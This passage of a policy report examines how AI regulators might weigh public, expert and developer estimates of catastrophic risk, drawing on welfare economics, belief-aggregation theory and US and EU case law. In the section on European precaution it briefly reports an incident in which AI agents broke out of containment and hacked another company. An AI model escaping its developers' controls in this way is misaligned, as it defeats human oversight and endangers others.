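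| Harm that residents believe in, per unit | Units used before | Units used after | Gain per resident, on the regulator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (too high) | 75 | 100 | $312.50 |
| $5 (correct) | 100 | 112.5 | $265.63 |
| $0 (too low) | 125 | 125 | $312.50 |

Treatment helps residents who overestimate the harm because they stop avoiding so much of the water. Residents who underestimate the harm still use too much, but the water does them less damage. In this example the two effects are equal, so the regulator would pay the same for treatment in either town, and more than in a town where people judged the harm correctly.

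This symmetry depends on people bearing the consequences of their own mistakes, and with catastrophic AI risk they don't. A person who overestimates the danger and avoids AI loses only the benefit of using it, but a developer who underestimates the danger and releases a system exposes everyone else to it. An AI regulator therefore has to consider both the direction of people's errors and who is making them.

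### Fear as a cost

Fear is unpleasant even when it is unfounded. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, shows that people's expected welfare depends on both the objective risk and the risk they perceive. The objective risk determines how likely they are to be harmed, while the perceived risk determines how much they suffer from fear and what they do to avoid the danger. Even a paternalist who is certain that the public is wrong therefore has to take its beliefs into account.

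This doesn't commit the paternalist to the public's estimate of the risk. *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed* (Johansson-Stenman 2002) argues that governments should ultimately care about people's welfare rather than their preferences, which may rest on mistakes. Its example is radon in drinking water, which raises the risk of lung cancer. People who have never heard of the danger would pay nothing to remove the radon, and would pay much more the day after learning about it, but removing it would reduce their risk equally on either day. Some might later persuade themselves that the danger was small, because they had been drinking the water for decades and couldn't undo that. They would then pay less again, though their risk of cancer had not changed.

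In the running example, relief from fear counts towards the missing 0.05, just as returned use does. It also applies better to AI than returned use does, because people can fear a catastrophe whether or not they use the product.

In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004) proposes that regulators treat fear like a headache or a cough, which they already include in their calculations. They would predict how many "fear-days" a rule would prevent and multiply that by a standard price per day, which they would get by asking people in interviews what avoiding such a day is worth to them. Suppose the benefit of 1 in the running example stands for $10 billion, so the missing 0.05 is $500 million. If a fear-day costs $20 (another invented number), the safeguard would have to prevent 25 million of them, for example by sparing 2.5 million people ten days of fear each.

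That seems possible for a technology that worries most of the population, but only if the safeguard calms people. Johansson-Stenman points out that people who overestimate a risk don't necessarily place a higher value on reducing it, because their beliefs may change less than the risk does. Suppose the safeguard cuts the real risk from 1% to 0.5%, but the public's estimate falls only from 10% to 9.8%. Judged by the public's beliefs, the safeguard would then be worth 0.1 instead of 2.5, and so less than it costs. It probably wouldn't prevent many fear-days either.

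Pricing fear also gives campaigners a reason to spread it, since more fear would justify more regulation. Adler limits this danger by treating fear as one effect among many. He rejects both the idea that perceived risk should determine regulation and the idea that regulators should count only deaths and injuries.

### Mistakes or values?

So far this report has treated the public's fear as either an error or a kind of suffering. Some scholars think it also shows what people value, which would give the regulator a better reason to follow it.

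Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, defends the experts. He describes a project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared how the public and its own experts ranked health risks. The public's top five included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high concern. The experts gave high rankings to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the public ranked last. The agency noted that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's ranking. If so, it was spending money on waste sites when it could have used that money to protect people from radon. Sunstein concludes that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk".

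In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein wanted to give more authority to experts who are insulated from politics and who use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a rule's good and bad effects in money. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that people's views about danger express their views about what a good society looks like, and that the experts would leave these out. Somebody who calls AI dangerous may, for instance, also be objecting to a few companies deciding everyone's future. An expert who corrects that person's probability estimate hasn't answered that objection, and a cost-benefit analysis may have no way to include it.

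Sunstein replied that these cultural influences on belief mostly result from people's limited reasoning, so they deserve no more respect than any other bias. A person's loyalties can't change whether a chemical causes cancer. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing what the public thinks about risk.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. In *Costs and Benefits*, a chapter of the 2005 book, Sunstein says that efficiency is relevant but hardly the only goal of regulation. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that the dry language of costs and benefits keeps the law out of a divisive fight over whose vision of society should win, and this may be the best defence of Sunstein's programme. A regulator who talks only about expected harm doesn't have to decide whether a world full of AI would be good.

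In *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) agree with Sunstein that errors of reasoning weaken the case for following the public, but they think that handing policy to experts has its own problems. They also largely reject the view that beliefs about risk deserve the same treatment as values.

Christiansen and Hallsson explain that if fear is just a mistake, a regulator who overrides it can claim to be respecting what people would believe if they thought harder. That claim is doubtful for AI, since the safety researchers in Field's survey, who had probably thought hardest about the danger, were the least inclined to call it overstated. The theory that people's cultural values shape their fears doesn't fit AI very well either. Christiansen and Hallsson cite a poll in which 15% of conservative Republicans and 79% of liberal Democrats accepted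 that humans are warming the planet, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no such split over AI.

A regulator can partly satisfy both sides by taking its probabilities from the evidence and its values from the public. The harm of 50 in the running example is partly a value judgment, because no test can show how bad it would be for humanity to lose control of its future. At the regulator's probability of 1%, the release is best without the safeguard if the harm is below 60, best with it between 60 and 140, and not worth allowing above 140. If the public considers a catastrophe only a quarter worse than the regulator assumed, the safeguard is worth requiring without anyone changing their estimate of the odds.

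### When the regulator has no better evidence

Happyville's director can be confident because ten excellent scientists agree and have test results to support them. No regulator has comparable agreement or test results for AI catastrophe. In *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, Salanié and Treich (2005) treat disagreement as a fundamental aspect of a risk. They note that public authorities seem unable to produce a consensus, perhaps because people don't find them credible.

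The experts may also be the ones who are wrong. Johansson-Stenman suggests that they may underestimate catastrophes because they lack good tools for quantifying them. He imagines a climate economist who has spent years on a model that leaves out unlikely disasters. This economist would find it more comfortable to conclude that the disasters wouldn't change the results than that the model is of little use. A regulator with many AI safety test results could make the same mistake about risks the tests don't cover.

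Officials can also be too cautious. Brookings' *Behavioral Public Choice* argues that the US Food and Drug Administration gives more weight to losses than to gains, and so keeps patients waiting for drugs that would help them. It recommends that agencies measure how common and how large a bias is in each case before using it to justify overriding people's choices.

If the regulator can't show that its estimate is better, it should at least consider that the public's might be right, even if it doesn't think this very likely. The safeguard becomes worthwhile at a risk of 1.2%. A regulator whose own estimate is 1% reaches that average by giving the public's estimate of 10% a weight of just over 2%. The best policy is to release the system with the safeguard at weights between that and 20%, and to block the release at higher weights. Giving the developer's estimate the same weight as the public's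 makes little difference, since with 5% each the average is still 1.4%, above the 1.2% threshold.

The weight a regulator gives the public's estimate should depend on where that estimate comes from. If millions of people believe in a 10% risk because they heard it from the same few researchers, the number of people who believe it adds no evidence, and the regulator would learn more by examining the researchers' reasons.

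Everyone in Portney's Happyville agrees, but when people disagree, the populist's decision depends on how their beliefs are combined. In the earlier example of 100 people, the average estimate is 5.9%, although 90 of them put the risk at 1%. A populist who adds up everyone's welfare, each calculated with that person's own beliefs, in effect uses that average. The release then has a value of −1.95, so the populist blocks it. A regulator who held a vote would allow it, because 90% of the public would vote in favor.

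A paternalist regulator has some advantages over the public even without a better estimate. It may have access to confidential test results, it can spend months on a question that most people consider for a minute, and courts or legislators can make it explain its reasons. These are good arguments for letting the regulator decide, but they support using its 1% estimate only if the tests or the months of work produced evidence for that number. If the regulator arrived at 1% by reading the same arguments as everyone else, neither it nor the public has a better claim to override the other, and it needs a way to choose that doesn't assume either is right.

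## Choosing a policy when no estimate can be shown to be right

A regulator that can't show whose estimate is right might look for policies that everyone supports, since this seems to avoid judging anyone's beliefs. This approach follows what economists call the Pareto principle, which holds that if every member of society prefers one option to another, the first is better. But people sometimes support the same policy because they disagree about probabilities, and then their agreement is a much weaker reason to adopt it.

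### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Suppose that in the running example the developer keeps the whole benefit of 1, the public bears the whole harm of 50, and a catastrophe would leave survivors and working courts. The public opposes the release, so the developer offers to pay it 60 if a catastrophe happens, in return for a subsidy of 0.5 now. The public puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so it expects to gain 0.5 from a release on these terms. The developer puts the chance at 0.1% and expects to gain 1.44. Both now prefer release to a ban.

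| True probability | Public's gain | Developer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | −4.5 | −4 |
| 1% | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | −0.49 | 1.44 | 0.95 |

The public accepts because it thinks the developer will probably have to pay one day, and the developer offers because it is almost sure it won't. No single probability makes both of them better off, because the public gains only if the risk is above 5% and the developer gains only if it is below 2.5%.

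The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that such agreement has no moral weight. An observer needs a reason to call one option better, and people's preferences alone don't provide one. People may all want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. If they all want it for the same reasons, the observer can adopt those reasons, but the observer can't consistently adopt reasons that contradict each other.

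Mongin doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. The public and the developer can each defend their side of the deal, and the problem arises only when the two defences are combined. He also separates the Pareto principle from democracy. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic decisions too, but not one that calls democracy into question. A parliament that voted for the deal would still have the authority to make it, but the regulator couldn't treat the vote as evidence that the deal was good for people.

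Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a fix in 2012, which *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) compares with its own criterion. Their fix still requires that everyone expects to do at least as well under their own beliefs, and also requires at least one probability under which everyone would do at least as well. The developer's deal fails this test because no such probability exists.

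Without the subsidy, the deal would pass. The public would gain at any risk above zero and the developer at any risk below about 1.7%, so a shared estimate of 1% would justify it to both. But if the public's estimate of 10% is right, the release has a total value of −4. The repair screens out deals that are pure bets, but a deal both sides want can pass if a single probability would justify it to both, even if that probability is wrong. The repair also cannot settle the original dispute, in which the public wants a ban and the developer wants to release without paying anyone, because it applies only when both sides agree.

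### Policies that are better under every estimate

Brunnermeier and colleagues take a stricter approach, which they introduce with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow contained natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to find out. Each expected to gain $35. But the $100 would only pass from one man to the other, so together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

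An outsider can therefore condemn the bet without knowing anything about pillows. Brunnermeier and colleagues generalise this into a belief-neutral criterion. Policy x is better than policy y if

total expected welfare of x under p ≥ total expected welfare of y under p, for every reasonable belief p

with a strict advantage under at least one of them. The reasonable beliefs are normally everyone's own beliefs and all weighted averages of them. In the running example, that means every probability from 0.1% to 10%.

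Because the values in the example change in a straight line with p, the regulator only has to check the two ends.

| Choice | Value at 0.1% | Value at 10% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release instead of a ban | 0.95 | −4 | None |
| Add the safeguard at a cost of 0.3 | −0.275 | 2.2 | None |
| Add an equally effective safeguard at a cost of 0.02 | 0.005 | 2.48 | Better |
| Add an equally effective safeguard at a cost of 3 | −2.975 | −0.5 | Worse |

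Any safeguard that halves the risk at a cost below 0.025 meets the criterion, because even the developer's estimate justifies it. The regulator could therefore require cheap safeguards without winning an argument about probabilities, but the criterion would not help with the expensive ones that people dispute.

When the criterion can't rank the options, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in the market. In the running example, that means release without the 0.3 safeguard, which is what the developer wants. The advice makes sense for the financial trades they mostly had in mind, where the losses fall on the people who disagree. It is harder to defend when other people are affected too. A legislature could just as well decide that companies may not release a system until they can show that release is better under every reasonable belief, and the same criterion would then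 lead to a ban.

The range of estimates a regulator counts as reasonable matters as much as the default. Published estimates of p(doom) run from 0% to almost 100%, and a regulator who counted 0% as reasonable could never approve a safeguard that cost anything. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow the planner to drop beliefs it knows to be wrong, but in this case the regulator would need grounds to rule out every estimate below 1.2%, including its own, before it could require the 0.3 safeguard.

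*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who hold a range of beliefs instead of a single number. It weakens the Pareto principle to avoid spurious unanimity, in which people support the same policy for contradictory reasons, and finds that society must then keep every combination of the beliefs people consider plausible. It also shows that spurious unanimity can occur even when people agree on a range. Two people who both accept 0.1% to 10% but want different things can support the same policy because one relies on the low end and the other on the high end.

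Partial agreement helps more when it concerns an average. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who all know the average accident rate but each believe that the accidents will happen to someone else. None of them wants to wear a seat belt, yet a seat-belt law is better under every belief consistent with that average. Similarly, suppose ten AI developers agree that their systems carry an average risk of 1.5%, but each puts its own at 0.1%. None would volunteer for the safeguard, which costs 0.3 per system. But the safeguard is worth an average of 0.375 per system, whichever systems turn out to be dangerous, so the regulator can require it of all ten.

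Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume the planner knows that some people have distorted beliefs, for example because they overreact to noisy signals. They exclude disagreement between people who started from different assumptions. There is so little evidence about catastrophe that much of the disagreement over AI could be of that kind. If so, it is less clear why a regulator should disregard each person's own expectations.

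### Averaging the estimates

The regulator can always get an answer by pooling the estimates into one number, but the answer depends on the formula. The arithmetic mean of 10%, 1% and 0.1% is 3.7%. At that risk, release is worth −0.85, or about −0.23 with the safeguard, so the regulator should block it. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers' product, is 1%. This matches the regulator's own estimate, at which it should allow the release without the safeguard.

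The arithmetic mean suits a regulator who believes that one of the three parties is right but can't tell which. If each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is a third of 10% plus a third of 1% plus a third of 0.1%.

The geometric mean suits a regulator who thinks that all three estimates are imperfect readings of the same quantity, with errors that multiply. That is plausible for AI, because people often build their estimates by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Someone who overestimates each of three probabilities by a factor of two gets a result eight times too high. If being ten times too high is as likely as being ten times too low, the public's and the developer's errors cancel out and leave 1%.

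With the geometric mean, the regulator also gets the same result whether it pools estimates before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose a worrying test result multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean gives 9.4% in either order. (This is exact only if the regulator averages odds instead of probabilities, but the difference hardly matters when the numbers are small.) The arithmetic mean gives 28% if the regulator pools first and 21% if everyone updates first. This gap disappears if the regulator also gives more weight to the people whose views the test supported, as it should if it thinks one of them is right.

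For a decision about catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is the better choice, because expected harm depends on the average probability, which can be far higher than a typical estimate. If the regulator settles on 1% but thinks the truth could as easily be 10% or 0.1%, it should again use 3.7%, the average of the three. The geometric mean is a safe guide only when pooling has removed most of the uncertainty, and pooling three guesses won't do that. A single estimate of 0% also makes the geometric mean 0%, however worried everyone else is.

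Giving the public, the regulator and the developer equal weight is hard to defend under either formula. If the regulator instead pooled one estimate per citizen, the developer's staff would barely affect the result.

Pooling also rewards exaggeration. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) models a society that collects probability estimates, pools them and invests public money accordingly. Although everyone in the model wants the same thing and has the same attitude to risk, people still have a motive to exaggerate their beliefs to pull the decision towards what they think is right. In the running example, a regulator using the geometric mean would require the safeguard if the public reported 18% instead of 10%. With the arithmetic mean, the developer would have a motive to report a lower estimate, but even reporting 0% wouldn't get the release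 approved.

### A planner who distrusts everyone's beliefs

All of these methods assume that the truth lies somewhere among the beliefs people hold, but a cautious regulator may worry that everybody is wrong. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025) begins with experts who make conflicting predictions about AI, from medical progress to human extinction, and a policymaker who has to regulate it anyway. The planner in the paper's model knows no more than anyone else and fears that the true probabilities differ from every person's beliefs. Mudekereza proves that such a planner will adopt one person's beliefs instead of averaging everyone's.

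The planner judges each policy by

V = the minimum, over all p, of [expected utility under p + λ × R(p, Q)]

Q is the set of beliefs the planner takes seriously, and R(p, Q) is the relative entropy between p and the nearest belief in that set. This extends multiplier preferences from a single best guess to several, with λ in place of θ.

The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the planner must respect a unanimous preference for a policy only when people rank the possible outcomes the same way and prefer the policy under every belief they consider plausible. The planner can then choose any closed, convex set of people's beliefs and mixtures of them as Q. Mudekereza also assumes that the planner chooses the Q that gives the highest welfare under the best policy.

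A larger Q can never raise the score on this measure, because it gives the imagined adversary more ways to do damage with little penalty. So the planner shrinks Q to a single belief. That belief won't be a compromise, because a mixture of two beliefs never scores higher than the better of the two.

The table for the running example uses a λ of 20. The ambiguity-averse person who acted on a 1% estimate as if it were 11% had the same degree of distrust.

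| Belief adopted | Value of release | Value with the safeguard | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's 10% | −14 | −8.2 | Ban, worth 0 |
| Regulator's 1% | −1.12 | −0.39 | Ban, worth 0 |
| Developer's 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.59 | Release, worth 0.78 |

The planner adopts the developer's estimate and releases the system, which is a strange outcome for someone who started out worried about being wrong. This happens because the rule for choosing Q selects the belief under which welfare is highest. Choosing beliefs this way is wishful thinking, and a regulator has no reason to do it.

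Mudekereza also considers a planner who must keep the whole range, as Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend. Averaging still has no effect, because the planner values every policy as if only people's own beliefs were in the set. In the example, the adversary would start from the most pessimistic of these beliefs, so the planner would act on the public's 10% and ban the system. A planner with the same fears can therefore follow either extreme, depending on a rule that is unrelated to the evidence.

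Averaging becomes possible again under demanding conditions. The planner has to respect unanimity more broadly, including when people want different things. People's tastes must differ enough that, for each person, there is some pair of outcomes that only they care about. Their ranges of plausible beliefs must also overlap, because the planner may now use only beliefs that everyone whose interests count finds plausible. If the public, the regulator and the developer each insist on a different single number, the planner has to ignore the interests as well as the beliefs of all but one.

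To get one pooled number, Mudekereza assumes that each person takes seriously every belief within a certain distance of their best guess, and that this distance is just large enough for all the ranges to meet at one point. With relative entropy as the distance, the three estimates in the running example meet at about 3.9%, a weighted average that puts 38% of the weight on the public's estimate and 62% on the developer's. The regulator's estimate gets no weight because it lies between the other two and doesn't affect where they meet. Weighting all three equally would give 3.7%, the plain average that Stone called a "democratic" pool in 1961. The regulator would block the release at either figure.

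This would work only if the developer accepted that a risk 39 times its own estimate was plausible, and the public accepted that the risk might be well under half of what it believed. A regulator could check this by asking people for the highest and lowest figures they consider reasonable. If all the ranges overlapped only between 1.2% and 2.8%, releasing with the safeguard would have the highest expected value at every figure in that overlap.

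Mudekereza's planner also gives more weight to people with narrower ranges because they seem to know more. This rule is risky for AI because a developer who claimed certainty would gain more influence than one who admitted doubt, and nobody could check the claim.

### Paying to prevent a disaster that people disagree about

Disagreement can also change how much people are willing to spend on prevention. In *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Baker, Hollifield and Osambela (2018) model an economy of optimists and pessimists who agree on how much damage a disaster would do but not on how likely it is. Either group is large enough to block a policy, so the government can raise only a tax that both accept. Baker and colleagues fit the model to financial-market data and compare it with a similar economy where everyone shares one belief.

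The paper distinguishes two kinds of prevention. A seawall makes a rise in sea level harmless, while another policy might stop the sea from rising. In the paper's simplest model, people would pay the same for either if everyone agreed on the odds. In the full model, disagreement lowers willingness to pay for policies like the seawall by about 17%, because people can use private insurance instead. Pessimists can buy insurance that looks cheap to them, and optimists are glad to sell it because they don't expect to pay out.

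Both sides enjoy this trade, and eliminating the disaster would end it, so willingness to pay falls by another 15 percentage points, to 32% below the level without disagreement. These figures assume the groups can compensate each other as part of a political bargain. If they can't, the total drop is about 40%.

Mongin's objection applies to this result. Each side values the bets because it expects to win them, so part of the support for leaving the disaster in place is spurious. Baker and colleagues avoid the issue by asking what voters would consent to rather than what would be good for them.

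The mechanism also depends on insurers being able to pay claims. Baker and colleagues assume complete and frictionless markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome. But nobody can collect on a policy after human extinction, so optimists have no useful insurance to sell and pessimists have no private substitute for prevention. Both the 17% and the further 15% should then disappear. Even a disaster with survivors might bankrupt the insurers. If the developer in the deal above could pay only 5 of the promised 60, the public would expect to lose 5 from the release, counting its subsidy, and would refuse the deal.

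The political obstacle remains, and may be worse. Suppose three equally large groups hold the three estimates in the running example and would share the harm equally. If they can compensate each other, they would together pay up to 0.925 for the safeguard, the same as if they all put the risk at 3.7%. The public would pay most of it because it expects most of the benefit. If every group has to pay the same amount and has a veto, the most they would together agree to spend is 0.025, because the developer's group would reject anything higher.

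## How law limits the weight given to public fear

Regulators can rarely choose freely among these decision rules, because statutes and court rulings often determine whose estimate of a danger regulators must use and what they can do for people who think the danger is greater. Most of the important cases predate modern AI and concern subjects such as nuclear reactors and animal feed.

### Fear of a nuclear accident

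In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other was shut down for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until the commission had decided whether the reactor was safe. A residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy objected that a restart would cause severe psychological harm to people living nearby. The commission refused to take evidence on this.

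The residents initially won in the U.S. Court of Appeals. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the court held that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, covered harm to mental health. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983).

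Nobody disputed that fear can damage health, but the U.S. Supreme Court read the statute as covering only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. Restarting the reactor would release warm water into a river and create more fog, and the commission had studied both. The residents' distress would come from the risk of an accident and their perception of it, and the justices considered this chain of causes too long. They also worried that covering such distress would require agencies to have psychiatric expertise and to distinguish people whose fear had made them ill from people who simply hated the policy.

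The commission could therefore rely on its own estimate. It had concluded that the risk at the undamaged reactor hadn't changed significantly since 1972, despite the accident next door. The justices acknowledged in a footnote that the group's members saw a much greater risk of another accident than the commission did, but they didn't consider who was right.

The ruling allowed the commission to ignore the residents' fear in its environmental review but did not forbid considering it, and Congress could still require agencies to consider such fear. In the running example, relief from fear might supply the missing 0.05 that would justify the safeguard, but this ruling wouldn't require an American regulator to count it. Residents would probably do no better today, because the Supreme Court read the same statute narrowly again in 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

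The justices told people with policy objections to use "the political process" instead. Local people had already opposed the restart by a wide margin in a non-binding vote in 1982, but the reactor restarted in 1985.

### When a federal limit overrides local fear

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 goes further and forbids some authorities to act on fear at all. American towns help decide where phone masts go, but they may not refuse one because of its radio emissions if those emissions meet the Federal Communications Commission's limits, however many residents think the mast is dangerous. The town of Oyster Bay, New York, refused permission for antennas on water towers after residents objected, mostly on health grounds. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the health objections could not support the refusal.

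This works well only if the federal estimate is good. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission decided to keep its 1996 limits on radiofrequency exposure. In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), a federal appeals court found that the commission hadn't properly explained why those limits protected people from harms other than cancer, including the effects of long-term exposure. The court sent the decision back to the commission without finding the limits unsafe or suspending them. A regulator that wants to override the public therefore needs reasons that a court can check.

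Congress may soon decide whether AI gets a similar rule. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), no federal statute overrode state AI laws in late November 2026, although a presidential order had set up a task force to challenge them in court. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. If Congress accepted the 1% estimate in the running example and decided against the safeguard, a state whose voters put the figure at 10% could still require it under a federal minimum, but not under a rule like the one for phone masts.

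### The agency's odds and the public's values

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, also requires federal agencies to use the best information they can reasonably obtain, and to adopt a rule only if they can explain why its benefits justify its costs. In 2025 President Trump extended White House review under the order to independent agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

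The agency provides the probabilities in these calculations, but some of the values come from the public. For instance, the $10 million that Jones used for a statistical life reflects how much extra pay people want for taking small risks. A public that dreads catastrophe could therefore influence a rule through how much it values avoiding one, but not by insisting that the probability is 10%.

Some statutes also require regulators to show a minimum level of danger before they act. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the Labor Department hadn't shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. The main opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant but a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. One in a thousand is the developer's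 own estimate in the running example. The opinion also let the department make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

Legislatures have much more freedom than agencies to act on public fear. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that ordinary economic laws may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A state legislature could probably ban the release in the running example just because voters feared it, unless the ban broke some other constitutional or federal rule.

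Voters may be starting to use this power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. But people also object to data centres for local reasons, such as noise and electricity bills, so the poll doesn't show how many voted out of concern about catastrophe.

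### Precaution in Europe

Under the precautionary principle, European Union law allows authorities to act against a possible danger before scientists can say how large it is. *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the European Commission applies the principle. The communication is only guidance, but the principle itself is in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that it covers human health as well as the environment.

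The European Commission's communication states that decision-makers must take account of public fears, but that fear alone doesn't justify a restriction. Officials must first identify a possible harm and obtain a scientific evaluation that states what scientists don't know. They should consider minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept, and may choose to do nothing or to fund research. If they restrict something, the measure must be proportionate and open to review as the science develops. Officials may also weigh the public acceptability of each option, so fear can also count when they choose a response.

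A case about animal feed tested these ideas. In 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned four antibiotics farmers used to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass this resistance on to people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that Danish evidence on one of the drugs, virginiamycin, didn't justify a ban. The committee also said a new Danish study on live rats added nothing.

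Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. It complained that the Council was pursuing "zero risk" and putting political expediency before science, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the judges let authorities act without conclusive proof of a danger, but not on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" with no scientific support. The Council could reject its committee's advice if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality, and it had done so, partly by relying on material in the committee's own report. The judges left the acceptable level of risk to politicians because the scientists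 had no democratic mandate and "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

Under this approach, a European regulator couldn't replace its scientists' 1% estimate with the public's 10% just because many people believed it. But politicians could respond to the same fear by tolerating less risk. If they set the limit at 0.5%, the developer in the running example would have to add the safeguard, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% by the regulator's estimate. If they set it at 0.2%, they would have to block the release, as the public wants, even though nobody had changed their estimate. They would still have to show that such a strict limit was proportionate.

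It is less clear whether AI catastrophe would count as purely hypothetical. The Council could point to antibiotic resistance that doctors and vets had already observed, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. But there is evidence about some of the steps that might lead to one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The incident shows that AI agents can get past their developers' controls, but we can infer little from it about the chance that they will kill large numbers of people. A court that followed *Pfizer* would probably accept compulsory testing on this evidence more readily than a permanent ban.

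Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. They accept that scientists don't agree on the probability, and rely on the risk being above zero and the harm being enormous. That test is much easier to meet than the one in *Pfizer*, since almost any imaginable disaster has some chance of happening. It also gives a regulator little guidance in cases like the running example, where the developer agrees that the risk is above zero and still opposes the safeguard.

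### California's veto and its aftermath

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, submit to outside audits and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that any California rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science", though he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

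Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that it was "patently absurd" to suggest the bill had no basis in evidence. His office cited strong public support and a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have higher priority. Neither is evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the risk at 1% might also want more safety research.

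Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, they agreed that model size shouldn't be the only test. Yet SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also applies only to very large models, so his objection to SB 1047 was probably not just about size. The bigger difference between the two bills is that SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information.

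In September 2026, Newsom revived several of the measures he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes this to growing public alarm after a series of hacks by AI agents and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported that in November he presented an 85-page plan in Washington and said that "anxiety levels are at 12 out of 10". It is hard to tell how much he was responding to public fear and how much to new evidence, because the hacks were a source of both.

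The table compares the three sets of rules. The last column comes from Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the danger | Developer, with outside audits | Developer, which must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Independent auditors with a state licence |
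| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement | State can order it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 48 hours |

The recommendations are not yet law, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until they return on 7 December.

### Whose estimate the AI laws use

*California SB 53* (2025) mostly relies on the developer's estimate of the risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets no minimum probability. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and the model has to contribute to the disaster by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers decide which capabilities count as dangerous, assess their own models and publish a summary.

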